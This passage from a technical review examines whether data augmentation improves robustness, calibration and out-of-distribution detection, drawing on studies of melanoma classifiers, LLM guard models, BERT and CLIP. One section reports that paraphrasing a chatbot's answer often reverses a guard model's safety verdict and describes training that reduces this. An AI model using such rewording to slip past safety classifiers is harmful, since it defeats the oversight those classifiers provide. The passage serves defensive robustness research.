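| TrivialAugment | 88.0 | 1.8 | 88.4 | 1.7 |

All four augmentations lowered ECE on both networks and changed AUC by at most 1.5 points in either direction. May and colleagues cite an earlier medical study in which Mixup, CutMix and Cutout similarly improved the calibration of ResNets but not their AUC. They conclude that augmentation leads to safer diagnosis.

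ECE alone can't support that conclusion. A program that answered "benign" with 100% confidence for every image would be right 55 times out of 56, so its ECE would be 1.8%. This matches the best result for B0 and nearly matches the best for B2, yet the program would miss every melanoma. If it reported 98.2% confidence instead, its ECE would be zero. Its AUC would be 50% in both cases, so the real networks are clearly much better at telling melanomas from benign lesions, which ECE doesn't measure.

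The drop from 5.0% to 1.8% on B0 is meaningful because the unaugmented network did worse than the constant answer. But benign images make up 98% of the data, so the improvement could come almost entirely from them. A doctor needs to know whether lesions given a 40% chance of melanoma turn out to be melanomas 40% of the time. Checking that requires a separate measurement of calibration among the images with high melanoma scores, which May and colleagues don't report.

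The paper also doesn't specify whether the ECE was measured with or without the shift that its loss function applies to the logits, and the two values could differ greatly. To compensate for class imbalance, the loss adds $\tau\log\pi_y$ to the logit of each class $y$ during training, where $\pi_y$ is that class's share of the data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the shift. With $\tau=1$, training fits the shifted logits to the true probabilities. If the shifted logits give an image a 2% chance of melanoma, removing the shift multiplies the odds by 55 and raises the chance to 53%.

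The test split has about 3,300 images, of which only about 59 show melanomas. That is too few to measure AUC to within a point, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It does not measure robustness or OOD detection, so it has no results for blurred photographs or for skin diseases absent from the training data.

### Text

Changing a text without changing its meaning is harder than distorting a photograph. Deleting "not" from a film review, for example, can leave a readable sentence with the wrong label. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that simple edits such as swapping, inserting or deleting random words helped small text classifiers but often make large language models worse. Paraphrasing is gentler, and the newest controlled study to measure two of the three properties uses it.

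#### Paraphrases for guard models

A guard model checks whether a chatbot's answer is safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that rewording an answer often reversed the guard model's classification. Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models, without human labels, to score all paraphrases of an answer alike. This approach is similar to AugMix's consistency loss.

For each set of paraphrases, the method picks one target safety score and penalises each paraphrase according to how far its score is from that target. The target depends on whether the scores are lopsided. If a minority look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, and if a minority look much less safe, it is the 75th. Otherwise it is the 40th. The method doesn't use the average because it can drift towards "safe". For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.46, but the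 target is 0.2.

The flip rate below is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase reverses the verdict, averaged over answers initially judged unsafe, unclear and safe. Pinneri and Louizos measured ECE on BeaverTails, a separate set of answers with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Flip rate before (%) | Flip rate after (%) | ECE before (%) | ECE after paraphrase training (%) | ECE with temperature scaling only (%) |
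|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9 | 18.2 | 28.7 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 32.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 | 15.7 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 38.5 |

Robustness to rewording improved for all six models, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points for five, and calibration improved for four. The ECE of the smaller Granite model nearly doubled, although Pinneri and Louizos write that the Granite models kept their good calibration. Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than their method for every model, although they call the calibration gains comparable.

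Combining paraphrase training with temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE for five of the six models, which suggests that paraphrase training improves calibration beyond what temperature scaling achieves alone. Part of this gain may be an artefact of the temperature search, which stopped at 5. The original LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models all hit that limit, so a higher temperature might have calibrated them better without retraining.

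Augmentation may have damaged labels here too. A small language model was used to filter out paraphrases that changed the original meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning, according to human ratings. A very strict cut-off raised this to 92% but rejected more than 90% of the true paraphrases. Some of the training pairs may therefore have trained the guard models to treat statements with different meanings alike.

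The paper's "out-of-distribution" test uses writing styles absent from training, such as pirate talk and mock Shakespeare, so it is another test of robustness. The paper does not measure detection of unfamiliar inputs. The gains carried over unevenly. For LLaMA Guard 8B, augmentation reduced the share of flipped verdicts from 58% to 37% among answers first judged unsafe but raised it from 6% to 10% among those first judged safe.

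#### Mixup for BERT

The older *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the other pair of properties, calibration and detection. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort news posts, scientific abstracts and questions by topic, and applied Mixup to the words' numerical representations. Mixup lowered ECE on all six datasets, by 2 to 5.5 points, although they had chosen the blending strength to minimise ECE on held-out data. Temperature scaling lowered ECE further than Mixup on four of the six.

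Mixup also raised the detection score on all six, but the score is unusual. It averages the F1 score, which combines the share of unfamiliar texts the detector catches with the share of flagged texts that are unfamiliar, over confidence thresholds from 0 to 50%. Kong and colleagues chose it because they want confidence on unfamiliar texts to be low, not just lower than on familiar ones. In their example, a model gives familiar texts 90% and 95% confidence and unfamiliar ones 80% and 85%. Its AUROC is 100%, but its detection score is zero because every unfamiliar text gets more than 50% confidence.

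A method can therefore do well just by lowering confidence everywhere. When film-review sentences were the unfamiliar texts, Mixup raised the score from 21.7 to 31.8. Temperature scaling raised it to 32.6, although it should barely change how the texts rank by confidence. Mixup's gain is therefore not evidence that it separates familiar texts from unfamiliar ones any better.

Kong and colleagues' own method is more promising. It trains the network on two kinds of altered example. For the first, it moves a text's representation slightly towards another text's and blends 10% of the other text's label into the original label. For the second, it pushes the representation further, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on the result. The method had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all six datasets and a detection score of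 63.9 on the film reviews. Without the second kind of example, that score fell to 43.9. Kong and colleagues did not test robustness to altered text.

#### Studies of a single property

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, augmented the training text of Polish safety classifiers with typos, missing accents and look-alike characters. On a set of 520 harmful prompts written in a different style from most of the training data, the average F1 score over five categories rose from 60.1% to 61.1% for one language model and from 15.8% to 21.1% for another, but fell from 28.2% to 26.9% for a third. They don't compare calibration with and without augmentation.

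Górski and colleagues' test set is imbalanced like the melanoma data, but here the positive class is the majority, with 505 of the 520 prompts counting as crime. Adding 340 machine-written crime prompts to the training data raised the F1 score for crime from 67.5% to 98.5%, but flagging all 520 prompts as crime would also give 98.5%. They warn that always answering "crime" gives 91.0% on their pooled F1 score, and they rely on the average over categories instead.

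In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write outliers for training, a text version of Outlier Exposure. They report far fewer false positives on nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar text datasets, with accuracy still high. Their headline results don't cover calibration or robustness.

Evidence from training language models from scratch is even less relevant. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares augmentations on a 150-million-parameter model, but evaluates them mainly by how well the model predicts held-out text, not by robustness, calibrated uncertainty or out-of-distribution detection.

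### Large pretrained image models

CLIP and similar models learn from huge collections of captioned web images, which already include drawings, blurry snapshots and odd camera angles. Blending fractals into a few thousand more photographs may therefore add little. There seems to be no published controlled test of this idea that measures at least two of robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection.

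Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the benefits of pretraining. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) notes that fine-tuning CLIP-type models often makes them noticeably less robust to changed inputs. The remedies it discusses keep the fine-tuned network close to the original or average the two, and don't rely on augmentation. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) identifies fine-tuning as the main source of CLIP's miscalibration when many separate devices train the model together. For detection, *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) fine-tunes part of CLIP on generated images that lie just outside the known classes. Each paper concerns a different property, and none shows how ordinary augmentation would affect the other two.

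Pretraining does not guarantee good calibration. On 15 categories of news posts, Kong and colleagues found that BERT was more accurate than an older network without such pretraining (87.4% against 83.9%) but had more than twice the ECE (9.5% against 4.0%). Mixup therefore still had a lot of overconfidence to correct.

Among the image studies, the melanoma study comes closest to testing whether augmentation still helps after large-scale pretraining, since both of its networks had trained on ImageNet and still had a lower ECE with augmentation. But EfficientNets are small, ImageNet is much smaller than CLIP's training data, and the study has no networks without pretraining for comparison. Krumpl and colleagues' four vision transformers can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because their training differed in too many ways. A proper test would involve training one design with and without large-scale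 pretraining, fine-tuning each version with and without augmentation, and measuring robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection on the four resulting networks.
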